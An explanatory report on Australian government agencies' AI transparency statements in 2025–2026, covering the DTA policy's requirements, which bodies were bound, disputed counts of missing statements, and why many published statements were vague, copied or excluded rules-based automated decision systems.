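# Missing and vague AI transparency statements from Australian government agencies, 2025–2026

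## What agencies had to publish by February 2025

An AI transparency statement is a public web page or document in which an Australian government agency describes how it uses and governs artificial intelligence (AI). The Digital Transformation Agency (DTA), which oversees digital policy for the federal government, required most federal agencies to publish one by 28 February 2025. The following Monday, the technology news site InnovationAus reported in *Dozens of agencies miss major AI transparency deadline* that almost 40 per cent of these agencies had missed the date. Researchers later had trouble finding many of the statements and learned little from some of those they found.

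The requirement came from the *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government* (the AI policy), which the DTA released in August 2024 (Pan, Gong and colleagues, *The Creation and Analysis of Government AI Transparency Statements in Australia*, 2026). It took effect on 1 September 2024, and version 2.0 replaced it in December 2025. Australia has no statute on government use of AI. In *AI Transparency in Practice*, an evaluation from the ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society (ADM+S), Weatherall, Bello y Villarino and Sinclair (2026) call the policy the only mandatory federal document they know of that deals specifically with the public sector's use of AI.

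The 2024 policy required two things of each agency: naming an accountable official, and publishing a transparency statement on its own website within six months. A companion document, the Digital Transformation Agency's *Standard for AI transparency statements* (2024) (the Standard), set out what each statement had to contain.

Under the *Standard for accountable officials* from the Digital Transformation Agency (DTA), an agency's accountable official was responsible for carrying out the AI policy, acted as the DTA's contact and took part in cross-government meetings on AI. The policy did not make the official responsible for the agency's individual uses of AI, though an agency could add that responsibility. It could also split the role among several people or give it to the chair of a committee. Officials had to tell the DTA about any new use that the agency rated as high-risk, and why.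 They did this by email, and agencies did not have to mention these notices in their public statements.

The government's stated aim was to build public trust. The DTA wrote that clear and consistent statements would do this and make it easier to compare how agencies adopt AI. It also wrote that people should be able to feel confident that agencies check whether their AI systems work and guard against harm. In *Most Australian government agencies aren't transparent about how they use AI*, Bello y Villarino, Sinclair and Weatherall (2025) write that the government sought this trust without legislating. They contrast that choice with the royal commission into Robodebt, an automated scheme that raised unlawful debts against welfare recipients. The commission had identified the lack of legislated safeguards for automated decision-making as a shortcoming.

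### Which agencies the policy bound

The Public Governance, Performance and Accountability Act 2013 (reproduced on AustLII) divides Australian federal bodies into corporate Commonwealth entities, which are bodies corporate legally separate from the Commonwealth, and non-corporate Commonwealth entities, which are legally part of it. The Department of Finance's *Duties of accountable authorities and complying with government policies* gives the Reserve Bank as an example of a corporate entity and the Department of Health as an example of a non-corporate one. The AI policy bound non-corporate entities. The DTA encouraged corporate entities to publish a statement but did not require it.

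Whether an agency had to publish a statement depended on its legal form, not on what it did with AI. The National Disability Insurance Agency, which runs the national disability support scheme, was only encouraged to publish one. In February 2025 it advertised a tender for technology to predict people's support needs and told suppliers they could propose AI, as Information Age reported in *Government agencies fail AI transparency test* (2025). By March it had still not published a statement. Cat Walker, a disability advocate who had spent years seeking information about the systems behind the scheme's support plans, told the outlet she was disappointed that the agency did not have to publish one.

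The policy also excluded the defence portfolio and the national intelligence community (as defined by the Office of National Intelligence Act 2018). These bodies could voluntarily adopt parts of the policy where doing so would not compromise national security.

The duty to publish clearly applied to government departments. It was less clear whether it applied to non-corporate bodies that Parliament has set up under their own legislation, often with some independence from ministers, such as the Australian National Audit Office. Their legislation may limit how far government policy applies to them, and the Department of Finance suggests taking legal advice where the two seem to conflict. Some bodies did not know they had a duty to publish. The DTA acknowledges in a footnote to the current edition of its *Standard for AI transparency statements* that it did not reach a small number of them,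 including the Australian Accounting Standards Board, until 26 March 2025, almost four weeks after the deadline.

### What a statement had to contain

Version 1.1 of the Standard, the 2024 text, has eight required items. Weatherall and colleagues list seven because they quote wording that matches a later edition, in which the DTA merged the fourth and sixth items below. *How transparent will you be*, a guide the law firm Mallesons wrote for agencies before the deadline, shows how lawyers read several of the items.

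1. Why the agency uses AI or is considering it. Mallesons advised agencies to cover planned systems as well as those already running.
2. The agency's AI use, classified by usage pattern and domain. These are the DTA's two sets of categories, the first for what the AI does and the second for the area of work it serves.
3. Any use in which members of the public deal directly with AI, or AI significantly affects them, with no person in between. This takes in two rather different situations: a chatbot that answers questions, and a system that decides on its own whether someone is entitled to a payment. Mallesons expected many of the former and few of the latter.
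4. How the agency monitors whether its AI systems are effective. A description of governance arrangements or processes was enough, and agencies did not have to publish any results.
5. Compliance with applicable legislation and regulation. Agencies did not have to name the laws they had considered.
6. What the agency does to identify harm to the public and protect people from it. Mallesons suggested describing risk assessments carried out before a system goes into use, as well as any remaining risks that the agency had decided to accept.
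7. Compliance with each requirement of the AI policy. In 2025 this meant, above all, confirming that the agency had an accountable official, since the other mandatory duty was to publish the statement itself.
8. The date of the most recent update.

Agencies had to write their statements in clear, plain language, in line with the government's style manual, and avoid technical jargon. They had to give a public email address for enquiries, or direct readers to one, but it did not have to be the accountable official's. They also had to review their statements at least once a year, and sooner if their approach to AI changed significantly or something else made the text materially inaccurate.

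The rules on where to put the statement were looser. It had to be on the agency's public website, and the DTA recommended but did not require a link in the site's global menu, which appears on every page and usually includes the privacy policy. An agency could therefore meet the Standard with a page that few visitors would find. Accountable officials were supposed to email the link to the DTA so that it could compile a list of statements, but the Standard did not commit the DTA to publishing that list.

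### Usage patterns and domains

The second item in the Standard comes closest to describing what an agency does with AI. The DTA defined four usage patterns in 2024 and has since expanded the list to seven in Appendix D of the AI policy.

| Usage pattern | What the AI does | Examples from the DTA |
|---|---|---|
| Decision making and administrative action | Guides an official's decision, or makes the decision alone | Systems that determine eligibility for a service |
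| Analytics for insights | Finds patterns in data or makes predictions | Risk detection, forecasting |
| Workplace productivity | Handles routine office tasks | Scheduling, summarising documents |
| Image processing | Recognises objects or faces for official purposes | Facial recognition at the border, spotting pests in cargo |

The six domains are scientific work; policy and legal work; service delivery; law enforcement, intelligence and security; compliance and fraud detection; and "corporate and enabling", which covers internal functions such as finance, human resources and IT.

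A hypothetical agency that pays grants to small businesses uses two AI systems. One is an office assistant that summarises documents and drafts emails. The other is a model, trained on past claims, that flags suspicious new ones for an officer to examine. The assistant belongs under workplace productivity, in the corporate and enabling domain. The fraud model belongs under analytics for insights, in the compliance and fraud detection domain, and Mallesons would classify such a system the same way. If officers rely on the model's flag when they decide whether to pay, the agency should probably add decision making and administrative action, because that pattern includes systems that only guide a human decision maker. The Standard sets no threshold for how much officers must rely on a system before that pattern applies.

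A grant applicant reading the statement would find two patterns (workplace productivity and analytics for insights), leaving aside the possible third, and two domains (corporate and enabling, and compliance and fraud detection). Agencies had to list both patterns and domains but did not have to say which pattern went with which domain. The same four labels would fit an agency that uses an assistant to summarise fraud investigators' case files and an analytics model to forecast its own staffing costs. The applicant therefore could not tell from the labels whether the agency was running their claim through a fraud model.

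The third item might not help them either. An officer examines each flagged claim, so the agency could reasonably report that no AI affects the public without human involvement.

A fraud check could also be left out of the statement if it did not count as AI. The DTA adopted the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) definition of AI, which depends on whether a system infers from its input how to produce an output. If the agency replaced its model with a fixed rule that flagged every claim above $20,000 without a receipt, the rule would probably not count as AI. The DTA noted in its classification that some automated decision-making falls outside the definition. Robodebt relied largely on averaging people's annual income, a calculation that would probably have fallen outside it too.

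The definition is otherwise broad. Mallesons warned agencies that it covers speech-to-text software and assistants such as Siri that come built into commercial products, as well as chatbots.

### What agencies could leave out

Agencies did not have to list individual uses of AI or give details of them, such as a system's name, its supplier or the data behind it. The DTA encouraged agencies to take an inventory of their uses so that they could classify them properly, but they did not have to publish the inventory. Lucy Poole, the DTA official overseeing the policy, told Information Age that agencies only had to give "an overview of their intended AI use". Lizzie O'Shea, who chairs the advocacy group Digital Rights Watch, argued that transparency standards should cover the data that goes into AI models as well as what comes out.

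A short common format has some merit, because nearly 100 agencies, some of them small, had to write a statement, and one of the DTA's stated purposes was to allow comparison between agencies. But two agencies with identical labels can use AI quite differently, as the grants example shows, so the comparison is limited unless agencies volunteer more detail. Mallesons advised agencies to include real examples of how they used AI and the safeguards for each use.

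### What made the duty binding

The mandatory transparency statements have only an indirect basis in statute. According to the Department of Finance, government policies do not in themselves create legal requirements for the people who run agencies. However, section 21 of the Public Governance, Performance and Accountability Act requires the head of a non-corporate entity to govern it in a way that is not inconsistent with government policy. That section concerns how the head runs the agency and does not mention AI or web pages. The Act requires corporate entities to comply only with policies that the government has applied to them through a formal instrument called a Government Policy Order.

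Weatherall and colleagues think a member of the public who took an agency to court for failing to publish a transparency statement would be unlikely to succeed. In judicial review, where a court examines whether the government has acted lawfully, Australian judges have traditionally been reluctant to grant a remedy for breach of a policy, as opposed to legislation. A litigant could cite section 21, but its general duty not to govern inconsistently with policy looks like a weak basis for ordering an agency to publish a statement.

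The DTA set no penalty for missing the deadline or publishing an inadequate statement. Bello y Villarino and colleagues call the requirement "binding in theory but toothless in practice" and contrast it with the rules in the United States, where federal agencies must stop using AI systems they fail to assess and register. Their comparison with Britain suggests that a firmer obligation may not be enough, because many departments there failed to list their systems even after the AI register became mandatory.

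The remaining pressure on agencies was softer and came mainly from auditors, who can embarrass an agency but cannot fine it. Mallesons told agencies to expect audits of their compliance with the AI policy and noted that the National Audit Office was already auditing the Australian Taxation Office's adoption of AI.

Some related duties have a firmer legal basis. Weatherall and colleagues note that the Freedom of Information Act 1982 already requires agencies to publish the rules and practices they use in decisions affecting the public, which arguably covers some uses of AI. A 2024 amendment to privacy law will require many agencies to describe their automated decision-making in their privacy policies from 10 December 2026.

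## How many statements were missing, and why the counts disagree

An AI transparency statement could be missing because the agency had not published one, or had published it where people could not find it. Most of the counts came from researchers searching government websites, and a failed search does not show which. The Bureau of Meteorology, for example, had a statement dated 21 February 2025, a week before the deadline. Weatherall and colleagues searched for it that October, first with software and then by hand, but did not find it until November. They guess that they had searched the bureau's old website while the statement was on the test version of a new one, which went live on 22 October.

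The counts also cover different sets of bodies, which explains most of the disagreement. Some include only the agencies that had to follow the AI policy, and others add corporate entities, which were not required to publish statements.

### The first count

InnovationAus reported in *Dozens of agencies miss major AI transparency deadline* that 55 bound agencies had published a statement by Monday, 3 March 2025, and 37 had not, so 40 per cent of the 92 bound agencies were late. Information Age described the 55 as having met the deadline, but the deadline was the previous Friday, so the count could include a few that published over the weekend.

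Even then, it was unclear which agencies had to follow the policy. Information Age described the Australian Federal Police as an exempt agency that had published its statement voluntarily, but *Australian Government AI transparency statements* (2026), the DTA's public list of links, includes the police statement among the mandatory ones.

### How researchers looked for the statements

Weatherall and colleagues began their search in August 2025, almost six months after the deadline. They found no public list of the statements or of the agencies that had to write one, and no published figures on compliance. This surprised them, because agencies were supposed to have emailed links to their statements to the DTA.

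The researchers worked instead from a list supplied by the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner, the federal regulator for privacy and freedom of information. Of its 224 entries, 221 seemed to be distinct bodies, and the researchers matched 198 of these to a website in the government's official directory. Some of the others probably could not have published their own statements, such as the Attorney-General, a minister who shares a website with the Attorney-General's Department.

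The researchers wanted to know what a member of the public with some technical skill, but no list of agencies, could find. They wrote code that ran repeated Google searches for government pages with "transparency statement" in the title. The code extracted the text of 29 statements. When they changed it to collect links instead of text, it returned 110 links. They then searched the listed bodies' websites one at a time, with software and by hand, and found 101 links. They trust this search more, partly because it let them match each statement to an agency, and partly because the Google results could include bodies outside the policy, such as some courts.

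Bello y Villarino and colleagues published the early results in October 2025, reporting that only 29 agencies had "easily identifiable" statements and that a deeper search had found 101. The code could fail to extract text that a human could read, such as text in a PDF or on a page that loaded only as the visitor scrolled. A person who typed the same words into Google could therefore probably have opened many more than 29 statements.

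They would have had to know what to search for, though. Very few agencies had put the recommended link in their site's global menu, and Bello y Villarino and colleagues found many statements deep in subdomains or only after complicated manual searching. Someone who wondered how an agency used AI but had never heard of an "AI transparency statement" was unlikely to come across one.

### How much depends on the denominator

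Bello y Villarino and colleagues divided their 101 statements by the 224 entries on the commissioner's list and reported a compliance rate of around 45 per cent. They cautioned that the policy recommended but did not require publication for some of these agencies, and that some might share a statement. Even with those caveats, "compliance rate" is the wrong name for the figure, because the 224 entries include agencies that had no duty to publish.

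After the article appeared, the DTA contacted the researchers, and on 6 November 2025 it gave them a list of 92 agencies. The researchers understood the list to include every agency the DTA considered bound, and they understood the DTA's position to be that all 92 had complied.

The same month, Pan and colleagues, in a study led from the national science agency CSIRO, reported a quite different number of missing statements. They compiled a list of 194 federal bodies from official directories, then removed those in defence and intelligence, which left 174, and one more because of a restructure, which left 173. They searched each body's website with its own search function, where it had one, and looked through its policy and governance pages. They counted only documents that were accessible without a login and titled "AI Transparency Statement" or something very close. They found 101 statements,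 the same total as the ADM+S researchers, and 72 bodies without one.

Pan and colleagues write that they studied non-corporate entities, but there are not enough of those to fill their list. The official register, the Department of Finance's *Flipchart of PGPA Act Commonwealth entities and companies* (2026), has 104 non-corporate entities, 74 corporate entities and 17 government companies. That is 195 bodies in all, one more than the 194 the team started with, so they had probably compiled almost the whole register. Six of the 104 non-corporate entities belong to the defence portfolio, and at least three others are intelligence agencies, which leaves no more than 95 that the policy could bind. (The register is from June 2026, and the numbers may have been slightly different the previous November.)

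At least 78 of the 173 bodies in the CSIRO-led study were therefore not required to publish a statement. In March 2026 the DTA (2026) counted only 20 voluntary statements. If about 20 of those 78 bodies did publish one, close to 60 of the 72 bodies without a statement were not required to have one.

The table sets the counts side by side. The percentages are simple divisions of the published figures.

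| Count | Statements | Bodies | Share | Which bodies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InnovationAus, March 2025 | 55 | 92 | 60% | Bound agencies |
| Bello y Villarino and colleagues, October 2025 | 101 | 224 | 45% | Every entry on the information commissioner's list |
| The same 101 statements | 101 | 198 | 51% | Entries matched to a website |
| DTA, November 2025 | 92 | 92 | 100% | Agencies the DTA considered bound |
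| Pan and colleagues, November 2025 | 101 | 173 | 58% | Bodies outside defence and intelligence, bound or not |
| Weatherall and colleagues, February 2026 | 110 | 208 | 53% | The 198 above, plus ten from the DTA's list |
| DTA, March 2026 | 94 | 94 | 100% | Agencies the DTA considered bound |

The 101 statements can give a rate of 45, 51 or 58 per cent, depending on the number of agencies used as the denominator. Dividing by the 92 agencies the DTA counts as bound would give 110 per cent, because some of the 101 statements were voluntary.

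The 60 per cent from March 2025 and the 58 per cent from November are not directly comparable. The March figure leaves out 37 agencies that were required to publish a statement and were late, while most of the bodies left out of the November figure did not have to publish one.

### Checking the DTA's list of 92

The DTA gave the researchers the names of 92 agencies but no links to or copies of their statements, so the researchers compared the names with what they had already found. Their data included 81 of the agencies. The other 11 were the Bureau of Meteorology and ten agencies that had not been on the information commissioner's list, which lacked even the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet.

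So there was only one agency on both lists whose statement the researchers had failed to find. This is hard to reconcile with their October article, which said they could not find the required statements of many agencies. This result also supports most of the DTA's claim. By November 2025, nearly every agency on the DTA's list had published something, and a patient searcher who knew which agencies to check could find it.

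The researchers looked for statements from the ten agencies they had not searched before and found nine. They found neither a statement nor a website for the tenth, the Australian National Preventive Health Agency, which ceased operations in 2014 according to the government's directory. The DTA had nonetheless recorded this agency as having published a statement, probably without trying to open it.

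Weatherall and colleagues also found statements from 23 bodies that were not on the DTA's list, and thought most of these bodies were probably bound by the policy. The register is mostly consistent with the DTA's omissions. Fourteen of the 23 are corporate entities, such as the National Library of Australia and Food Standards Australia New Zealand. Seven do not appear on the register as separate entities, and the Department of Veterans' Affairs belongs to the defence portfolio. The remaining body is the Australian Skills Quality Authority, which regulates vocational training. It is a non-corporate entity, and the DTA now lists its statement as mandatory.

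The 14 corporate entities also cast doubt on the October article's remark that the researchers had struggled to find any statements from agencies that were only encouraged to publish. The researchers had found at least a dozen such statements, but had apparently mistaken the agencies for ones that were required to publish.

The DTA also included the four parliamentary departments and the Parliamentary Workplace Support Service, but Weatherall and colleagues consider all five outside a policy written for the executive. The Department of Finance classes them as non-corporate entities, so the DTA had a reasonable case based on their legal form, though that does not settle whether an executive policy can bind the staff of Parliament. Excluding them would reduce the DTA's count from 92 to 87.

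### Checking the list of 30

In February 2026 Weatherall and colleagues published their own list, starting from 100 bodies for which they had found no statement. (Their totals are slightly off, since 110 statements and 100 bodies without one add up to 210, more than their total of 208 bodies.) They removed bodies that were clearly corporations, courts, international bodies, or defence or intelligence agencies, and some that another agency's statement might cover. This left 30 that were "potentially within the scope of the policy".

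The register divides the 30 as follows.

| Status on the register | Number | Bodies |
|---|---|---|
| Corporate entity | 17 | Australian Curriculum, Assessment and Reporting Authority; Australian Film, Television and Radio School; Australian Human Rights Commission; Australian Institute of Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander Studies; Australian Institute of Marine Science; Australian Pesticides and Veterinary Medicines Authority; Australian Renewable Energy Agency; Australian Sports Commission; Civil Aviation Safety Authority; Creative Australia; Housing Australia; Indigenous Business Australia; National Disability Insurance Agency; National Film and Sound Archive; National Gallery of Australia; Reserve Bank of Australia; Torres Strait Regional Authority |
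| Not on the register | 12 | Australian Anti-Slavery Commissioner; Australian Competition Tribunal; Companies Auditors Disciplinary Board; Executive Director of Township Leasing; Financial Reporting Council; Gene Technology Regulator; Merit Protection Commissioner; Office of the Registrar of Indigenous Corporations; Remuneration Tribunal; Repatriation Medical Authority; Safety, Rehabilitation and Compensation Commission; Takeovers Panel |
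| Non-corporate entity | 1 | Net Zero Economy Authority |

The policy did not bind the 17 corporate entities. Where an earlier record exists, their corporate status does not seem to be recent. The Department of Finance's *List of Commonwealth entities and companies* (May 2025) already classed the Renewable Energy Agency, the Human Rights Commission, the pesticides authority and the marine science institute as corporate. The department has also confirmed in a letter that the National Disability Insurance Agency is corporate.

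Weatherall and colleagues had singled out the Renewable Energy Agency as one that should be bound and so might be non-compliant. They thought the Human Rights Commission might be exempt to protect its independence, but found its silence "slightly ironic" because it had itself called for transparency about AI. The commission's legal form was enough to exempt it.

The 12 bodies missing from the register are harder to judge. The Department of Finance explains in its *PGPA Act Flipchart and List* that such a body is not a Commonwealth entity or company, though it may be another type of government body. Some of these bodies operate inside a larger entity. The National Native Title Tribunal, for example, shares an administrative entity with the Federal Court, and that entity's statement could cover them both. If the 12 have similar arrangements, they may have had no separate duty to publish. A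 company in a dispute before the Takeovers Panel would still have to work out whose statement to read before it could learn whether the panel uses AI.

Only the Net Zero Economy Authority was clearly a bound agency by its legal form. It was not among the DTA's 92 in November 2025, but by 26 March 2026 the DTA was linking to its statement as a mandatory one. It may have published late, or the researchers may have missed its statement.

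The DTA's list of 92 left out at least two bound agencies, the Net Zero Economy Authority and the Australian Skills Quality Authority, and included one that no longer existed. Correcting those errors gives 93. The DTA's total had reached 94 by the end of March 2026, so it must have made at least one other change.

### The DTA's faulty records

Besides its mistake over the defunct health agency, the DTA had marked some agencies as non-compliant when they had published statements, according to emails the Senate released in 2026. Email filters had caught some replies. The DTA had to correct what it had told a Senate committee, and explained that it had relied on a "desktop review".

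A desktop review usually means checking what is available from one's desk, without asking the people concerned. This method has the same weakness as the researchers' searches, because an official who cannot find an agency's transparency statement may record it as unpublished. If the agency emails a correction, it does not help if a filter catches it. Agencies that placed their statements poorly may therefore have added to the number that the DTA believed were missing.

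The Australian Communications and Media Authority, the broadcasting and telecommunications regulator, was one of the agencies that complained to the DTA. APS AI Tracker's *Australian Communications and Media Authority*, a page on a site that records changes to the statements, offers some support for its side. Until a revision logged in April 2026, the authority's statement gave February 2025 as its date of first publication. This evidence is fairly weak, because the date is the authority's own and the tracker only began following the statement in November 2025.

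The missed deadlines returned to the news in 2026 with Wilson's ABC report, *Dozens of Australian government agencies miss AI transparency deadlines*, which presented them as the first failure of the government's decision to let agencies police their own use of AI instead of passing a single AI law. "Dozens" is consistent with the InnovationAus figure of 37, but the DTA's errors make that figure less certain.

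If the 37 came from the DTA's records, it may be too high because it may include agencies that had published on time. But it has not been shown that the agencies the DTA wrongly marked were among the 37, so subtracting them would be a mistake.

Other errors could make the figure too low. The DTA did not reach a few bodies until 26 March 2025. If they were not on its list before then, the 37 leaves out these bound agencies, which had no statement. If they were already on the list, the 37 includes bodies that had missed a deadline they did not know about. The two bound agencies absent from the November list may also have been absent in March.

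Some agencies seem to have been late. Weatherall and colleagues had to add 11 agencies from the DTA's list. Of these, the Royal Australian Mint dated its statement 6 March 2025, the Department of the House of Representatives 2 July and the National Audit Office 21 July. These dates are not conclusive, because an agency might have replaced an earlier statement. But the number of late agencies would fall below 24 only if the DTA was wrong about at least 14 of the 37.

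## What made published statements vague or incomplete

By November 2025 nearly every agency that had to publish an AI transparency statement had done so, but the statements were not always informative. Weatherall and colleagues collected 110 statements, and one team member read and coded them all. The researchers began by checking each statement against the Standard, but soon found that an agency could answer every required item and still tell the public very little about its use of AI, which they call "literal compliance". Other agencies left out required items, and a few statements were so vague that the researchers could not tell whether the agency used AI at all.

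Fourteen agencies said they did not use AI, and the researchers did not expect much more detail from them. Some of the 110 statements were voluntary, so an omission did not always breach the policy.

### Required items left out

Fourteen statements did not address human oversight, the Standard's item on AI that reaches the public with no person in between. Half of them came from agencies that were using AI. Weatherall and colleagues call this non-compliance, because every item in the Standard was mandatory. That may be harsh on agencies with no such uses, because in 2024 the Digital Transformation Agency asked for a "classification" of these uses but did not tell agencies to say if they had none. Still, readers could not know whether an agency that left out the item had nothing to report or had overlooked the requirement.

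Eleven statements did not record that the agency had appointed an accountable official, and eight of those agencies were using AI. The researchers accept that some may have told the DTA about their official without saying so publicly. Another seven agencies wrote that they had appointed someone but gave no details such as the person's role or contact information. The Standard required only a general email address, so these seven may have complied in full. The Australian Research Council went further and published its official's name, phone number and email address.

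Many agencies wrote that they were only piloting AI and would give details after the pilot. Weatherall and colleagues cite the National Anti-Corruption Commission as an example and point out that the Standard made no exception for trials. A trial that uses real case files can affect the people in them as much as a permanent system would.

### The Treasury's sentence

Nineteen of the 110 agencies answered the item on human oversight by repeating or paraphrasing the Standard. The Treasury, for example, said it had no AI that people "may directly interact with or be significantly impacted by without human intervention". Because this statement combines direct interaction, significant impact and the absence of human intervention, it would be true in several quite different situations. It does not necessarily mean that the Treasury keeps AI away from the public, although it sounds that way. The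 table gives hypothetical examples.

| Situation | Example |
|---|---|
| The agency uses no AI | Staff do all the work with ordinary software |
| AI neither deals with the public nor affects them | Staff use an assistant to summarise internal minutes |
| AI affects the public slightly, with no person involved | Software sorts incoming letters by subject |
| AI affects the public significantly, and an official intervenes | A model recommends refusing an application, and an official decides |
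| The public deal directly with AI, and an official intervenes | A chatbot drafts replies that staff check before sending |

The Treasury's sentence allows for the supervised chatbot if "without human intervention" applies to both interaction and impact. If the phrase applies only to impact, the Treasury was denying any direct interaction. On either reading, the sentence rules out a chatbot that answers the public unsupervised and a system that refuses applications on its own.

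Weatherall and colleagues conclude that nobody can determine from this sentence in the Treasury's transparency statement how the agency uses AI. That is true of the sentence alone, but the same version of the statement also described AI as an internal tool for workplace productivity and named Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, according to the revision history in APS AI Tracker's *Treasury*. The Treasury was therefore most likely using AI only for internal work. The same sentence would be much less informative from an agency that also ran fraud models or used AI to assess applications.

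The ambiguity came from the Standard's request for information about uses where the public might interact with AI, or be significantly affected by it, "without a human intermediary or intervention". An agency that had no such uses and put "we do not" in front of this wording would end up with a sentence much like the Treasury's. The DTA did this in its own statement, according to the copy on APS AI Tracker. The trade agency Austrade's sentence, also recorded there, is almost the same but ends with "human review", which matches a later edition of the Standard.

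Weatherall and colleagues blame the drafting of the Standard, not the agencies that copied it. They recommend asking separately whether the public interacts with an agency's AI, whether the AI significantly affects them, and whether it makes any decisions without human involvement. The DTA has since separated the first two questions.

Swift (2025), in *APS AI Tracker*, writes that many agencies adopt the DTA's model statement almost wholesale. The tracker's *How the Australian Government talks about its use of AI* reports 175 clusters of shared text across 112 statements by June 2026. The tracker rated the health department's statement as having no original text.

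That rating does not prove that the department copied anyone. The software detects matching passages but cannot show who wrote them first, according to APS AI Tracker's *About this tracker*. Smaller bodies may have borrowed the health department's text. Pan and colleagues note that independent bodies in the health portfolio work within the department's IT systems, and that small agencies often refer to the policies of the larger department they depend on. To learn how such an agency governs its AI, a reader may have to read the department's statement as well as the agency's own.

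### Whether and how agencies used AI

Weatherall and colleagues could not tell from five of the 110 statements whether the agency was using AI at the time. The office of the eSafety Commissioner, which regulates online safety, wrote that it "may employ AI across various corporate and enabling functions". This could mean that staff already used AI, used it occasionally, or might use it in the future.

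The Australian Federal Police wrote that its use of AI had focused on "exploring opportunities to enrich data". The researchers point out that enriching data could mean removing noise from a recording or predicting who might commit a crime. "Exploring" might just mean that the police had tested products with suppliers.

The copy of the police statement on APS AI Tracker, which may be a later version, explains more about why the force wants AI. The force has more data than people can process unaided, and it hopes to reduce how much child abuse material its members have to view. The police also write that they cannot publish a detailed list of uses. They may have good operational reasons, but they could probably still say, without naming any system, whether they use one that makes predictions about individuals.

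The Department of Agriculture, Fisheries and Forestry gave a longer but not much more informative answer, listing five general uses, including "Understand patterns and trends in large data sets". Two closely follow the DTA's descriptions of its usage patterns. Readers could not tell from the list whether the department was analysing farm inspections or its own staffing.

IP Australia, which registers trade marks and patents, said that members of the public deal directly with its fully automated trade mark checker. According to the Australian Public Service Commission's *Trade Mark Checker simplifies IP for business*, a business owner enters a proposed trade mark, and the tool uses AI-powered search to look for common grounds for rejection, such as similarity to an existing mark. The owner can then apply.

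The owner knows from IP Australia's answer that software produced the result and no staff member checked it. The Standard did not require this kind of detail, which Weatherall and colleagues argue people need to ask for more information or, where they have the choice, to withdraw their consent.

Some agencies also named the AI tools their staff could use. The Department of Finance allowed publicly available tools such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, while Austrade approved only Copilot. But readers cannot tell from a product's name what staff do with it. Pan and colleagues point out that an office assistant can help draft policy or summarise sensitive briefs, yet agencies mostly reported them under the mild label of workplace productivity.

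### Short statements that were hard to read

The CSIRO-led study by Pan and colleagues examined the language and contents of 101 statements. The statements had a median length of 498 words, compared with 4,379 words for the privacy policies of 50 popular mobile apps.

The statements were nonetheless about as hard to read as the privacy policies. The researchers used the Flesch–Kincaid grade level, which estimates how many years of US schooling a reader needs:

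Grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

The median reading grade was 14.16 for the statements and 14.07 for the privacy policies, which corresponds to about two years of college. The formula is crude, because an extra tenth of a syllable per word raises the grade by more than one. Long official names therefore raise the score even where the sentences are simple.

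The researchers also checked the statements against the government's advice on plain language. They had the AI model GPT-5 award one point each for using simple words, avoiding jargon, addressing readers with personal pronouns, and using inclusive language. The statements averaged 1.55 out of 4, slightly below the 1.84 average for a sample of 50 other documents from the same government websites.

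All of the statements passed the check for inclusive language, but none passed the one for simple words. The simple words check was probably too strict, since the researchers' examples of bureaucratic wording include "assess" and "prepare", which most adults understand. Each check was also pass or fail, so a statement that used "we" in some places and the agency's name in others could not get partial credit.

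One researcher checked GPT-5's scores on ten statements. Agreement between the researcher and GPT-5, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.70, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Pan and colleagues consider this substantial, but ten statements is a small sample. They also acknowledge that GPT-5 sometimes mistook abbreviations in the official names of laws and institutions for unexplained jargon. This may have counted against the AI statements in particular, because they often refer to laws and policies.

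For the contents, the researchers labelled all 2,923 sentences by theme. The table shows the themes that the Standard required.

| Theme | Statements that mention it | Average passages per statement |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance with laws and policies | 100% | 8.2 |
| Updates to the statement | 98% | 3.0 |
| Contact details | 94% | 1.7 |
| Monitoring and safeguards | 92% | 3.6 |
| Usage patterns | 91% | 3.4 |
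| Domains | 80% | 2.8 |
| Reasons for using AI | 79% | 1.7 |
| Impact on the public | 74% | 1.6 |

Agencies wrote about five times as many passages on compliance as on how AI affected the public, and about a quarter of agencies did not mention public impact at all. The 74 per cent that did may not have told readers much, because a single passage was enough to count, and a sentence like the Treasury's would qualify.

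The missing quarter is 26 statements, more than the 14 in which Weatherall and colleagues found no mention of human oversight. The two teams did not review exactly the same statements, and they looked for different things. For example, an agency that wrote only that staff check all AI output would have addressed oversight without mentioning the public.

### Automated systems that do not count as AI

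An agency could write a complete and specific AI transparency statement and still leave out systems that make decisions about people. Pan and colleagues found that agencies consistently excluded systems that follow fixed rules, because the DTA's definition of AI requires a system to infer how to produce its output. In its transparency statement, the Australian Taxation Office excludes "rules-based analytics", which it says often consist of if-then statements (ATO, 2025). The office kept this exclusion when it revised the statement in 2026, according to APS AI Tracker's *Australian Taxation Office*.

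The tax office followed the policy and told readers how it distinguished AI from other software. Pan and colleagues object to the distinction itself, because it depends on how a system runs and ignores where its rules came from. For example, analysts might train a model on past tax returns, find that a certain combination of deductions often goes with false claims, and write that combination into ordinary software as a fixed rule. The software would not infer anything, so it could fall outside the statement, but it would repeat any bias in the old returns. The tax office might have to include this rule because it also counts "any application of machine learning" as AI, but an agency that relied only on the DTA's definition could more easily leave it out.

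In October 2025, the federal information commissioner's office (OAIC) looked more broadly at automated decision-making. Its report, *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act*, published in January 2026, covers 23 agencies that federal laws authorise to make decisions by computer. Staff searched the agencies' websites, including their AI transparency statements, as a member of the public might.

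Of the 23 agencies, only four disclosed that they used automated decision-making, and none of those four made clear how they used it. Another nine mentioned it without confirming that they used it, and ten did not mention it. None of the 23 had published a policy on it.

These figures do not show that the 19 agencies were hiding something, because an agency may never use a power the law gives it. The OAIC did not ask the agencies whether they used automated decision-making. It searched for outside evidence and concluded that two of the 19 probably did, although its agency-by-agency results mark three.

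An AI transparency statement can mislead without being false. One regulator, which the OAIC does not name, stated that it did not use AI in compliance or decision-making without human oversight. The OAIC found from other sources that the regulator's online portal calculated fees automatically. If the calculation followed fixed rules, it was not AI and the statement was accurate, but a business reading the statement would not have learned that a computer calculated its fee. The OAIC criticised the regulator for describing what it did not do instead of what it did.

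Agencies that deal with vulnerable people often stated what they did not use AI for, which Pan and colleagues call "negative assurance". Their example is Services Australia, which pays welfare benefits and wrote that it did not use AI to process claims. Services Australia was also one of the four agencies that disclosed automated decision-making, and it had a web page explaining the types of automation it used, but a claimant might conclude from the sentence about AI that a person handles every claim. Pan and colleagues also say that agencies which promise human oversight rarely explain how staff review the AI's output or how often they step in.

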